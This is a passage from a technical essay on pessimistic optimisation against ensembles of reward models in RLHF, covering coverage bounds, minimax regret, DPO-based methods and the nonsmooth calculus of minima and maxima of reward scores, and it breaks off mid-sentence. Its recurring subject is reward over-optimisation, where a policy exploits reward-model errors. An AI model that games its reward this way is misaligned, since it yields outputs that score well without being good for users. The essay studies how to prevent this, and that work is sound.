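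Premise 1, that the truth lies in the set, assumes there is one true reward, but annotators disagree. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), trained in-house annotators and outside annotators labelled the same 209 pairs of responses, and the two groups agreed on 70%. Even if there is a single true reward, an ensemble of five networks will almost never contain it. The argument still holds if at least one member underestimates $\hat\pi$, but not if a shared error makes them all overestimate it. Enlarging the set makes premise 1 more likely to hold, but it also adds reward functions that underrate $\pi^\circ$, which weakens the conclusion.

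Coverage has a standard measure. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* uses

$$C^\circ = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \frac{\pi^\circ(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data. If $\pi^\circ$ always gives a response that makes up 10% of the data, the coefficient is 10. Without pessimism, the guarantee depends on the largest coefficient of any policy, and a response that makes up one part in 100,000 of the data pushes that to 100,000. So pessimism asks much less of the data. But it may still ask a lot when the responses are long texts. If $\pi^\circ$ is just 5% more likely than the data's source to choose each of 200 tokens, the ratio of the two probabilities for the whole response is about 17,000. Any useful guarantee for language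 models has to rely on reward models that generalise from one text to another.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove a bound that allows for this. Their coefficient $C$ compares the error a reward function can make about $\pi^\circ$ with the error it makes on the data, so it can be small even if the texts in the data differ from those of $\pi^\circ$. With high probability,

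$$J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\circ\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $R$ the range of the scores and $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the class of reward models. The gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, but the constants are huge. Take $R = 5$ and, generously, $C = \iota = 1$ and no KL term. The gap can't exceed 5 anyway, and the bound falls below 5 only at about 30 million comparisons. The theorem is useful for showing which quantities matter, and much less so as a promise about any particular model.

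### Baselines and regret

There is a hole in the argument as given. Since comparisons leave the zero point of the scores open, the worst case over all reward functions that fit them is minus infinity. The usual repair is to subtract the average score of a baseline policy under the same reward function:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\, \big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]\big\}.$$

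Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels any constant added to a reward function, even one that varies with the prompt. It also means that the worst case measures how much worse than the baseline the policy could be, rather than how bad it could be. The baseline scores zero under every reward function, so the chosen policy's worst case is at least zero. If the true reward function is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore no worse than the baseline.

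This makes the choice of baseline important. In the example with responses A, B and C, using C as the baseline subtracts 0.4 from every score, and the even mixture of A and B remains the best policy. With A as the baseline, the scores become 0, −1 and −0.6 under Model 1, and 0, 1 and 0.4 under Model 2. Any policy that sometimes picks B or C now scores below 0 under Model 1, so the best policy is to always pick A. Liu and colleagues advise using a baseline that the data cover, such as the preferred responses in the comparisons, because an error about the baseline weakens the guarantee as much as an error about $\pi^\circ$.

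Minimax regret measures a policy against the best that any policy could achieve under each reward function. The regret of $\pi$ under $r$ is $\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret across the set is smallest. Suppose the set contains two reward functions, one that gives response A 10 and B 0, and another that gives A 0 and B 1.

| | Probability of A | Average under first | Average under second | Largest regret |
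|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case reward | 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9.09 |
| Minimax regret | 10/11 | 9.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The worst-case rule mostly chooses B, to protect against the reward function under which no response earns much. Minimax regret mostly chooses A, because a wrong choice loses far more reward if the first reward function is right.

Regan and Boutilier (2009) argue for minimax regret in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their reward function is uncertain because a user has answered only some questions about it, such as whether an outcome is worth more than a given amount. A planner computes the policy with the least maximum regret, asks another question if that regret is still too high, and repeats. Any reward function consistent with the answers could be the true one, so a reward of 10 may well be correct. When one learned reward model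 gives 10 and another gives 0, the 10 may be the kind of error that over-optimisation exploits, and minimax regret would then favour policies that exploit it. This is a good reason to prefer worst-case reward for ensembles, even though regret handles the arbitrary constants equally well. Regret is also harder to compute, because it requires the best policy for every reward function considered.

### An adversary that becomes a supervised loss

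Liu and colleagues avoid a hard boundary between reward functions that fit the data and those that don't. Their adversary may choose any reward function in the class but pays for fitting the comparisons badly:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_r\, \Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + L(r)\Big\}.$$

The adversary lowers the policy's score, relative to the baseline, until the loss $L(r)$ rises too fast. A larger $\eta$ lets it lower the score further. Training against this adversary can be simplified in three steps, though it looks computationally demanding at first.

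First, swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is now the familiar one, $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z_r$, and its penalised score is the average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ over prompts. What remains is

$$\min_r\, \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y)\big] + L(r)\Big\}.$$

Second, rearrange the formula for $\pi_r$ to get $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$. Third, substitute this for $r$. The $\log Z_r$ terms cancel in the square brackets, and they cancel in $L$ too, because $L$ depends only on score differences. Up to a constant, the objective becomes

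$$\min_\pi\, \Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + L\big(\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses, and the second is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The effect of the adversary is therefore to train the policy to keep imitating good examples.

Liu and colleagues give a small example where this matters, with three responses and a single comparison in the data, in which $a$ beats $b$. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever $b$ has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided, so a policy can minimise the loss while giving a worthless third response half the time. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ to the loss makes the policy give $a$ every time.

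The swap in the first step assumes that for any two reward functions in the class and any weighting, the class contains a third that makes the adversary's objective no higher than the weighted average of its values under the first two, whatever the policy. Linear reward models satisfy this, but the average of two neural networks is generally not a network of the same size, so the equivalence is only approximate for neural networks. The theory also sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, which makes the weight of the imitation term fall as $1/N$. In practice developers tune that weight, and it's hard to tell from good results alone whether they come from pessimism or plain imitation.

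### Uncertainty in the last layer

A reward model's last layer is linear: the score is $\phi^\top e(x,y)$, where $e$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, and $\phi$ a vector of weights. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat $e$ as reliable and only $\phi$ as uncertain, which gives an infinite set of reward functions for the price of one network. The set is an ellipsoid around the trained weights $\hat\phi$:

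$$\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M \le b, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{data}} e\,e^\top, \qquad \|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}.$$

It is narrow in directions that the training responses represent well and wide in the others. For a policy $\pi$, let $g = \mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e]$ be the gap between its average representation and that of the reference responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst case over the ellipsoid is

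$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\,\|g\|_{M^{-1}},$$

so no search for the adversary's choice is necessary. The policy loses reward in proportion to how far its average has moved in directions where the data say little.

Zhang and colleagues object that pessimism about each response separately is too cautious. It would replace the penalty with $b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_y\|_{M^{-1}}\big]$, where $g_y$ is the gap for a single response. This is never smaller than the original penalty, because the average length of several vectors is never less than the length of their average. If $M$ is the identity and two equally likely responses have gaps $(3,4)$ and $(3,-4)$, each gap has length 5, but their average is $(3,0)$, with length 3. The second coordinates cancel because no single $\phi$ can overrate both responses in that direction. This extends the inequality from the start of this section to infinitely many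 members.

This does not establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that their method improves policies more effectively. A less cautious rule is better only if the extra caution was unnecessary, which depends on whether the ellipsoid contains the true reward. The theory behind the ellipsoid assumes infinitely wide networks, and in practice they choose $b^2$ from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by watching the uncertainty and the validation reward during training. They warn that too small a value excludes the true reward and misdirects the optimiser, and that too large a value limits how much the policy improves.

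Their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models are encouraging but don't isolate the difference between the rules. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, and people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The full method was compared with a policy trained on the same uncertainty estimate but penalised per response. It won 67% of comparisons and lost 30% on summaries of Reddit posts, and won 36% and lost 24.5% in dialogue. But the full method also used reference responses, and on the summaries it beat its own variant without them by 74% to 17%, a larger margin than over the per-response penalty. That variant wasn't compared directly with the per-response penalty, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from moving the worst case to the policy level.

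### Mixing the nominal and the worst case

Yan and colleagues share the worry about excessive caution but deal with it differently. They combine a nominal reward model $\hat r$, their best single estimate, with the worst of the others:

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] + (1-\lambda)\,\min_i \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i],$$

with the KL penalty left out here. They argue that the pure worst case leads to mediocre performance everywhere, that it depends too heavily on getting the uncertainty set right, and that it wastes what a good nominal model knows. Moving the first term inside the minimum shows that the mixture is itself a worst case, over the reward functions $\lambda\hat r + (1-\lambda)r_i$. These are the original members, each pulled towards the nominal one. So $\lambda$ does much the same job as $b$ in the previous method: it sets the size of the set.

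In the toy experiment, with eight prompts and eight responses, a policy trained on one reward model missed the best responses even though the annotator made no mistakes. Adding three reward models with different random seeds, with $\lambda = 0.4$, was enough for the policy to find them. The language model experiments use a network with five output heads, each of which predicts a score and a standard deviation. The most confident head serves as the nominal model. The formula takes the minimum per policy, but the experiments appear to use the lowest score among the heads for each response.

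Yan and colleagues report that, after 800 training steps, the mixture at $\lambda = 0.4$ gains an average of 2.42% over the nominal model alone. That figure matches an average of relative changes, and about 40% of it comes from a single test of school mathematics. Mean accuracy over their 15 accuracy benchmarks is 63.0% for the nominal model, 64.1% for the mixture, and 64.0% for the pure worst case ($\lambda = 0$). These results give little support to the objection that the pure worst case is mediocre.

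Taking the minimum may help partly by weakening the reward signal, much as a larger KL penalty would, and not only by identifying overrated responses. In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the heads' scores with random numbers. Training on the minimum of the random scores did less damage than training on one random score, and training on a constant did the least. The minimum of five independent standard Gaussian scores has a standard deviation of about 0.67, compared with 1 for a single score. A fair comparison between the minimum and a single model has to allow for this difference.

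### A pointwise minimum over implicit rewards

PEPO, the 2026 method that takes a minimum over several DPO-trained policies, returns to the pointwise rule. Each policy $\pi_\ell$ has the implicit score $\beta\log(\pi_\ell/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\zeta_\ell(x)$, where the second term is the average that gives the members a common zero. Putting the lowest of these scores into the formula for the optimal policy makes the reference policy cancel:

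$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\Big(\min_\ell\Big\{\log\frac{\pi_\ell}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \zeta_\ell\Big\}\Big) \;=\; \min_\ell\, \pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

A response is likely only if every member gives it a high probability. Suppose the $\zeta_\ell$ are zero and there are two members. One gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The minima are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the probability of the second response, on which the members agree, doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

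Nobody can compute the rescaling constant for real text, but sampling doesn't require it. The system draws a response from one member $j$ and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by $\pi_j e^{-\zeta_j}$, and otherwise tries again. The paper omits $e^{-\zeta_j}$ from the denominator, which allows the ratio to exceed 1. In the example, the system accepts half of its responses. Sampling takes longer when the members disagree more. The paper suggests that a model might answer "I do not know" after too many rejections.

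The guarantee has the form of the pessimism argument. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall against any policy $\pi^\circ$, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\circ\, e^{R}\, |\mathcal{X}|\, |\mathcal{Y}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses, and logarithmic factors are left out. The method needs no knowledge of $\pi_{\text{data}}$, whereas Liu and colleagues need a baseline that the data cover. This is useful when the responses in a dataset come from proprietary models whose probabilities are secret. But the proof covers only the tabular case, which treats every response as a separate item with nothing to learn from similar ones, and the number of possible texts makes the bound meaningless for language models.

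The theorem also sets the number of members at $3.5\log(|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{Y}|^2/\delta)$. For eight prompts, eight responses and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 33. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is more than 7,500, each trained on its own share of the data. In the experiments, the win rate fell in later epochs under plain DPO, and two or three members were enough to prevent this. On two of the models, adding more members made the results worse because each member had less data.

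Most of those experiments take the minimum for each token instead of each response, which is faster but isn't covered by the theorem. On Llama 8B, the token-level version beat the initial model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 69.7% for DPO with the supervised term. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2% and 72.4%. In a smaller test, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* found that exact sampling had a higher win rate than the token-level version but generated responses more slowly.

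## Directional derivatives and stationary points of a minimum and a maximum

An optimiser that improves a score in small steps needs the score's slopes, but the minimum of several scores has no gradient where the lowest scores tie but have different gradients. Whether these kinks arise depends on whether the optimiser changes the policy's parameters or the scored object itself, and on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging.

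### Where kinks arise

Suppose a policy with parameters $\theta$ writes text, and each response earns its lowest member score, $m(x,y) = \min_i r_i(x,y)$. For one prompt the objective is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, m(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[m(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

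As Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, this "score-function" estimator uses only the reward's value, so the reward need not be differentiable or even continuous. The pointwise minimum serves only as a weight on each sampled response. Ties cause no problem, because members that tie on a response give it the same weight. However, the estimate is noisier because the estimator ignores how the score changes between similar responses.

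Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) make the smoothness precise in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*. They assume that rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, that the expected squared length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is at most $c_1$, and that the expected size of its matrix of second derivatives is at most $c_2$. If a whole response counts as a single action, their result implies that the gradient of $J$ changes at a rate of at most

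$$L = R\,(c_1 + c_2).$$

For a softmax policy with one adjustable parameter per response, $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 1/2$ suffice, so $L = 1.5R$. The number of members does not appear, and the minimum of scores between $-R$ and $R$ stays in that range. Taking the minimum therefore leaves the bound as it was for a single reward model. (PPO's clipped objective contains a minimum of its own, over two versions of the policy update, which does create kinks in $\theta$. They would be there with one reward model too.)

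The policy-level worst case, $\min_i V_i(\pi_\theta)$, is different because it takes the minimum after averaging. Take responses A and B from the previous section, to which the two members give opposite scores of 1 and 0. If the policy gives A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and B otherwise, the two averages are $\sigma(\theta)$ and $1-\sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta=0$, the lower average has a left derivative of $1/4$ and a right derivative of $-1/4$, so it peaks at a kink. Subtracting the usual KL penalty, as *Projection Optimization* (2025) does, doesn't remove such kinks, because the penalty is smooth.

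Kinks also appear when the optimiser changes the scored object directly. A developer may adjust an image, a design or a latent vector (the internal code from which a generator makes an image) by passing gradients back through the reward models to that input $z$. The pointwise minimum is then a function of $z$, with a kink wherever the lowest members cross. This "pathwise" gradient uses the slope of the score, so it needs a more regular score. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) notes that the score only has to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. A minimum of differentiable members meets that condition, but a judge that awards whole marks from 1 to 10 doesn't, because its score jumps between marks and has zero slope elsewhere.

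Averaging over random noise in $z$ can also remove the kinks. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studies an agent that draws several noisy actions and keeps the best one. For any fixed noise, the best result has kinks where two draws tie, but ties have probability zero, so the expected best result is differentiable. Its gradient is the average of the gradients at the selected draws. The same argument applies to the minimum over reward models. If $r_1 = z$ and $r_2 = -z$, the minimum is $-|z|$. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ around a centre $\mu$, the slope of its average is $1 - 2\Phi(\mu/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it passes smoothly from 1 to $-1$ as $\mu$ increases. The curvature at $\mu = 0$ is about $0.8/s$ in size, so with very little noise the average is smooth but its slope changes almost as abruptly as at the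 kink.

### The slope at a tie

From here on, $f(z) = \min_i r_i(z)$ and $h(z) = \max_i r_i(z)$, and we assume each $r_i$ is smooth, although many neural networks are not. The same formulas apply to the policy-level worst case with $\theta$ in place of $z$ and $V_i(\pi_\theta)$ in place of $r_i(z)$.

At a kink there is no gradient, but there is still a definite slope in each direction. The directional derivative is

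$$f'(z;d) = \lim_{t\downarrow 0}\frac{f(z+td)-f(z)}{t}.$$

Let $I$ be the set of active members at $z$, the ones whose score equals the minimum. Every other member lies above the minimum by some margin, and because scores change continuously, a short enough step can't use up that margin. So only active members matter near $z$. They all start from the value $f(z)$, and member $i$ changes by $t\,\nabla r_i(z)\cdot d$ plus an error that shrinks faster than $t$. The lowest of them after the step is the one that rose least or fell most. Dividing by $t$ gives

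$$f'(z;d) = \min_{i\in I}\nabla r_i(z)\cdot d, \qquad h'(z;d) = \max_{i\in I}\nabla r_i(z)\cdot d,$$

where, for $h$, the active members are those that attain the maximum.

This is the finite case of a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states it for the maximum over a compact set, which may be infinite, and *Exploration in the Limit* (2026) uses the version for a minimum. If only one member is active, the function is differentiable and has that member's gradient. The function is also differentiable at a tie if all the active gradients agree, as *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) explains using a 1975 result by Frank Clarke.

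A minimum over more reward functions does not necessarily have more kinks. Zhang and colleagues take the worst case over infinitely many reward functions, given by an ellipsoid of last-layer weights. Exactly one set of weights gives the worst case unless the policy's average representation equals that of the reference responses, so the worst case can have a kink only where the two are equal. The minimum of a five-member ensemble has a kink wherever its two lowest members cross at different slopes.

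For the minimum, $f'(z;d) + f'(z;-d)$ is the smallest active slope along $d$ minus the largest. This is never positive, so the minimum bends downwards at a tie, like the ridge of a roof. For the maximum, the corresponding sum is never negative, so it bends upwards.

### Where the minimum stops

A point is directionally stationary for maximisation if $f'(z;d)\le 0$ for every $d$. No small step in any direction then gains at a rate proportional to its length, or "to first order". Every local maximum has this property, since a positive slope would lead to a higher point nearby. Checking infinitely many directions one by one is impossible, but for the minimum of smooth members a finite condition settles the matter:

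*A point is directionally stationary for maximising $f$ exactly when zero lies in the convex hull of the active gradients.*

The convex hull of the gradients is the set of all weighted averages $\sum_i w_i \nabla r_i$ with non-negative weights that sum to one. If some such average is zero, then for any direction $d$ the slopes $\nabla r_i\cdot d$ have a weighted average of zero, so the smallest slope, which is $f'(z;d)$, is at most zero.

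Now suppose zero is outside the hull. The hull is closed and bounded, so it has a shortest vector $p$, and $p\neq 0$. Take any active gradient $g$. The whole segment from $p$ to $g$ lies in the hull, so no point on it is shorter than $p$:

$$|p + s(g-p)|^2 \ge |p|^2 \quad\text{for } 0\le s\le 1.$$

Expanding the square, dividing by $s$ and letting $s$ go to zero leaves $p\cdot g \ge |p|^2$. A step along $p$ raises every active member at a rate of at least $|p|^2$, so $f'(z;p) > 0$ and the point isn't stationary. The vector $p$ is also the direction of steepest ascent. Along any unit vector $d$, the slowest active member rises no faster than the weighted average rate $p\cdot d$, which is at most $|p|$. The direction $d = p/|p|$ achieves that rate.

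So the minimum can peak where no member is stationary. With $r_1 = z$ and $r_2 = 1-z$, it peaks at $z = 1/2$, though both members have slopes of size 1 there and neither has a peak anywhere. For two active members, the condition requires the gradients to point in opposite directions, unless one of them is zero. The peak is also a stationary point of the weighted mean $\sum_i w_i r_i$ with the weights held fixed. The position of the peak determines these weights, so they don't have to be chosen in advance.

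Directional stationarity doesn't guarantee a local maximum. Let $z = (u,v)$, $r_1 = u^2 + v$ and $r_2 = u^2 - v$. At the origin the gradients are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which cancel, but the minimum is $u^2 - |v|$ and grows in both directions along the $u$-axis. Jiang and Chen (2022), in *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks*, recall a second-order condition that excludes such points. At a local maximum, the function can't curve upwards in any direction where its first-order slope is zero. The origin violates this condition along the $u$-axis.

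Curvature is irrelevant at a stationary point of the minimum only if the minimum decreases to first order in every direction, which requires zero to lie in the interior of the convex hull of the active members' gradients. In $n$ dimensions this takes at least $n+1$ active members, so an ensemble of five can meet the condition in at most four dimensions. Images and latent vectors have far more dimensions, so in most directions away from a peak of the minimum, the active members' curvature determines whether the minimum decreases. If every member is concave, the minimum is too, and any directionally stationary point is a global maximum.

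### Where the maximum stops

The condition for the maximum is much stricter. *A point is directionally stationary for maximising $h$ exactly when every active gradient is zero.* If some active member has a gradient $g\neq 0$, a step along $g$ raises that member at the rate $|g|^2$, and the maximum rises at least as fast. If all active gradients are zero, the slope of $h$ is zero in every direction.

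The maximum therefore never peaks at a tie between members with non-zero gradients. Every peak of the maximum is also a peak of each member active there, since no member ever exceeds the maximum. And the order of the two operations doesn't matter:

$$\max_z \max_i r_i(z) = \max_i \max_z r_i(z).$$

Optimising the maximum perfectly gives the same answer as optimising each member alone and keeping the highest score.

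Le Thi, Huynh and Pham Dinh (2026) prove a general result that contains this one in *A Unified Approach for Finding Directional Stationary Points of DC Programs*. A DC program minimises a difference of two convex functions, $a(z) - b(z)$. They show that a point is directionally stationary exactly when every subgradient of $b$ is also a subgradient of $a$. (A subgradient of a convex function is the slope of a plane that touches the graph at the point and never rises above it.) To apply this to $h$, suppose the members' gradients change at a rate of at most $L$. Adding $\tfrac{L}{2}|z|^2$ makes every member convex, and

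$$-h(z) = \underbrace{\tfrac{L}{2}|z|^2}_{a(z)} - \underbrace{\max_i\big(r_i(z) + \tfrac{L}{2}|z|^2\big)}_{b(z)}.$$

The smooth function $a$ has just one subgradient, $Lz$. The subgradients of $b$ include $\nabla r_i + Lz$ for each active $i$. For all of these to equal $Lz$, $\nabla r_i$ must be zero for every active $i$.

The classical method for DC programs has a weaker guarantee, which is that it converges to "critical" points, where $a$ and $b$ share a subgradient. For $h$ with this split, that means only that some weighted average of the active gradients is zero. Le Thi and colleagues also object that whether a point is critical can depend on how one splits the function, whereas directional stationarity depends only on the function.

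### Clarke stationarity and the bottom of a valley

Many results in nonsmooth optimisation use a weaker notion of stationarity that goes back to Clarke. The Clarke subdifferential at $z$ is the convex hull of all limits of gradients taken at points approaching $z$ where the function has a gradient. The point $z$ is Clarke stationary if this set contains zero. *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization* (Li, So and Ma, 2020) gives a readable account for minimisation, so its signs need flipping here.

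Clarke stationarity does not distinguish minima from maxima. For example, $|z|$, the maximum of $z$ and $-z$, has gradient $-1$ to the left of zero and $1$ to the right. The convex hull of these gradients is $[-1,1]$, which contains zero, so $z=0$ is Clarke stationary. But $z=0$ is the worst point for someone maximising $|z|$, and a step in either direction increases $|z|$ at rate 1. *Clarke Differentials and the Envelope Theorem in Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows more generally that zero belongs to the Clarke subdifferential at both local minima and local maxima. Changing the sign of the function only changes the sign of the set, so the condition is the same for maximisation and minimisation.

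Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that smooth functions have the same problem, since $z^2$ also has zero gradient at its lowest point. They offer a second example, which equals $z$ for $z\le 0$ and $z + z^2\sin(1/z)$ for $z>0$. This function passes through zero with slope 1, so zero is neither a maximum nor a minimum, but its gradient oscillates so much just to the right that the Clarke subdifferential at zero is $[0,2]$, which contains 0. (They print a directional derivative of 1 in both directions, but to the left it is $-1$.) The smooth and kinked cases also differ in how much an optimiser gains by leaving the lowest point. A step of 0.01 gains 0.0001 on $z^2$ and 0.01 on $|z|$, so an optimiser that stops at the kink forgoes a first-order gain.

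Between the two notions lies limiting stationarity. For a maximum of smooth members it requires zero to be one of the limits of nearby gradients, without forming the hull. The order of strength is

$$\text{local maximum} \Rightarrow \text{directional} \Rightarrow \text{limiting} \Rightarrow \text{Clarke},$$

and none of the arrows can be reversed. Four functions of one variable, each to be maximised, separate the notions at $z=0$:

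| Function | What happens at 0 | Clarke | Limiting | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(z,-z)$ | bottom of a valley | yes | no | no |
| $\max(0,z)$ | edge of a plateau, slope 1 to the right | yes | yes | no |
| $z^3$ | level for an instant, then rises | yes | yes | yes |
| $\min(z,-z)$ | peak | yes | yes | yes |

The three notions of stationarity coincide when maximising a minimum. Li and colleagues report that the Clarke subdifferential of a maximum of smooth members is the convex hull of the active gradients. The same holds for a minimum, so Clarke stationarity there is the condition proved above. Maximising a minimum is the regular case, meaning that ordinary directional derivatives agree with Clarke's version, which takes the steepest slope found anywhere near the point. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) notes that the notions coincide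 under regularity. Without regularity, according to *A geometric integration approach to nonsmooth, nonconvex optimisation* (2018), a Clarke stationary point can have a whole neighbourhood of improving directions, not just an isolated one. A guarantee of only a Clarke stationary point is therefore strong for the minimum of smooth reward models and much weaker for the maximum.

### One quality function, three pairs of errors

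A small example shows what these conditions do to true quality. Let the object have two adjustable features, $z=(u,v)$, with quality

$$q(u,v) = u - \tfrac12u^2 - \tfrac12v^2.$$

The true quality $q$ is 0 at the starting point $(0,0)$ and highest at $(1,0)$, where it is 0.5. Increasing feature $u$ improves quality up to a point, while feature $v$ only lowers it. Two members score the object as $q$ plus an error. The table gives the true quality at the global peak of each combined score.

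| Errors of the two members | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+2v$ and $-v$ | 0.5 | 0.375 | −1.5 |
| $+v$ and $+2v$ | 0 | −0.625 | −1.5 |
| $0$ and $-2u$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 or −1.5 |

In the first row the members have opposed errors, as one rewards the distraction and the other penalises it. At $(1,0)$ the active gradients are $(0,2)$ and $(0,-1)$. One third of the first plus two thirds of the second is zero, so the minimum is stationary there, and because both members are concave, this is its global peak. The mixture with those weights, $\tfrac13(q+2v)+\tfrac23(q-v)$, is exactly $q$. The ordinary mean weights the members equally, which leaves an error of $+v/2$ and puts its peak at $v = 0.5$. The maximum has its highest peak at $(1,2)$, the first member's peak, where the score is 2.5 and the quality is −1.5. It also has a lower peak at $(1,-1)$, with a score of 1 and a quality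 of 0, which an optimiser could reach from a slightly negative $v$. The true optimum $(1,0)$ lies between these peaks and is Clarke stationary for the maximum but not directionally stationary, because the maximum increases as $v$ moves away from 0 in either direction.

In the second row, both errors slope in the same direction. Increasing $v$ from $(1,0)$ raises both members' scores, so the minimum keeps rising until $(1,1)$, where $q+v$, the member with the smaller error, peaks. This move along $v$ loses all the quality gained along $u$. The minimum still does better than the mean, which peaks at $v = 1.5$, because it includes the smaller error rather than the average of the two.

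In the third row, one member is perfect and the other underrates every increase in $u$. The minimum never overestimates quality, so over-optimisation in the usual sense can't happen. But optimisation against it stops at $(0,0)$, where the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ cancel, so the object never improves. The perfect member alone would have reached 0.5. The mean doesn't help either, because its error of $-u$ exactly cancels the first-order benefit of $u$. For the maximum, $(0,0)$ is again a low point between two equally high peaks. One peak is the true optimum and the other is $(-1,0)$, where the second member overrates a bad object.

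### A first-order test for exploitable errors

The example generalises. Write $\varepsilon_i = r_i - q$ for member $i$'s error, and suppose that $z^*$ is a true optimum, so $\nabla q(z^*) = 0$, and that all members tie there. Then each member's gradient at $z^*$ is the gradient of its error alone, and

$$f'(z^*;d) = \min_i \nabla\varepsilon_i(z^*)\cdot d.$$

*The minimum can be raised to first order from a true optimum $z^*$ if and only if some direction raises every active member's error.* By the hull theorem, no such direction exists exactly when some weighted average of the error gradients is zero. The conditions for ruling out a first-order increase are stricter under the other rules. For a single reward model, its own error gradient must be zero. For the mean, the equally weighted average of the error gradients must be zero, and for the maximum, every error gradient must be zero. If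 the mean cannot be raised to first order from $z^*$, then neither can the minimum.

Suppose that the test fails, that quality falls by $\tfrac12|d|^2$ after a displacement $d$ from $z^*$, as in the example, and that the errors are linear. The mean then peaks at a displacement equal to the average error gradient, the maximum at one equal to the longest error gradient, and the minimum at $p$, the shortest vector in the hull of the error gradients. In the second row these displacements have lengths 1.5, 2 and 1, so the quality lost, which is half the square of each length, is 1.125, 2 and 0.5. The shortest vector in the hull is never longer than the average, so in this setting the minimum never loses more quality than the mean.

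The minimum need not lose less quality than the mean, though, and in high dimensions its advantage can disappear. If the error gradients are linearly independent, some direction raises all the errors at the same positive rate. Five gradients can easily be independent when the input has thousands of dimensions, so the minimum of five members will usually fail the test unless their errors are related in some special way. The minimum can still slow the optimiser down. For $k$ perpendicular error gradients of equal length $\ell$, the shortest vector in the hull has length $\ell/\sqrt{k}$ and is the same as the average. With five members, the minimum and the mean therefore both reduce the lost quality by 80% compared with one member. The minimum loses less than the mean when the gradients differ in length or oppose each other. For two perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3, the loss is 0.45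 under the minimum and 1.25 under the mean.

The tie at the optimum is also an idealisation, since members have different offsets. Suppose we add a constant $c$ to the second member in the first row of the table, making it $q - v + c$. The members now cross at $v = c/3$, and for $c$ between −3 and 6 the minimum peaks at that crossing, which lowers quality by $c^2/18$. The loss is only 0.005 for an offset of 0.3, but an offset of 3 loses 0.5, the whole gain. At $(1,0)$ only one member is active, so the test fails for every non-zero $c$, but the optimiser soon reaches the crossing, where the other member also becomes active.

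For sampled text the counterpart needs no derivatives. Suppose every member scores the best response $y^*$ correctly. Another response $y$ gets a higher minimum only if

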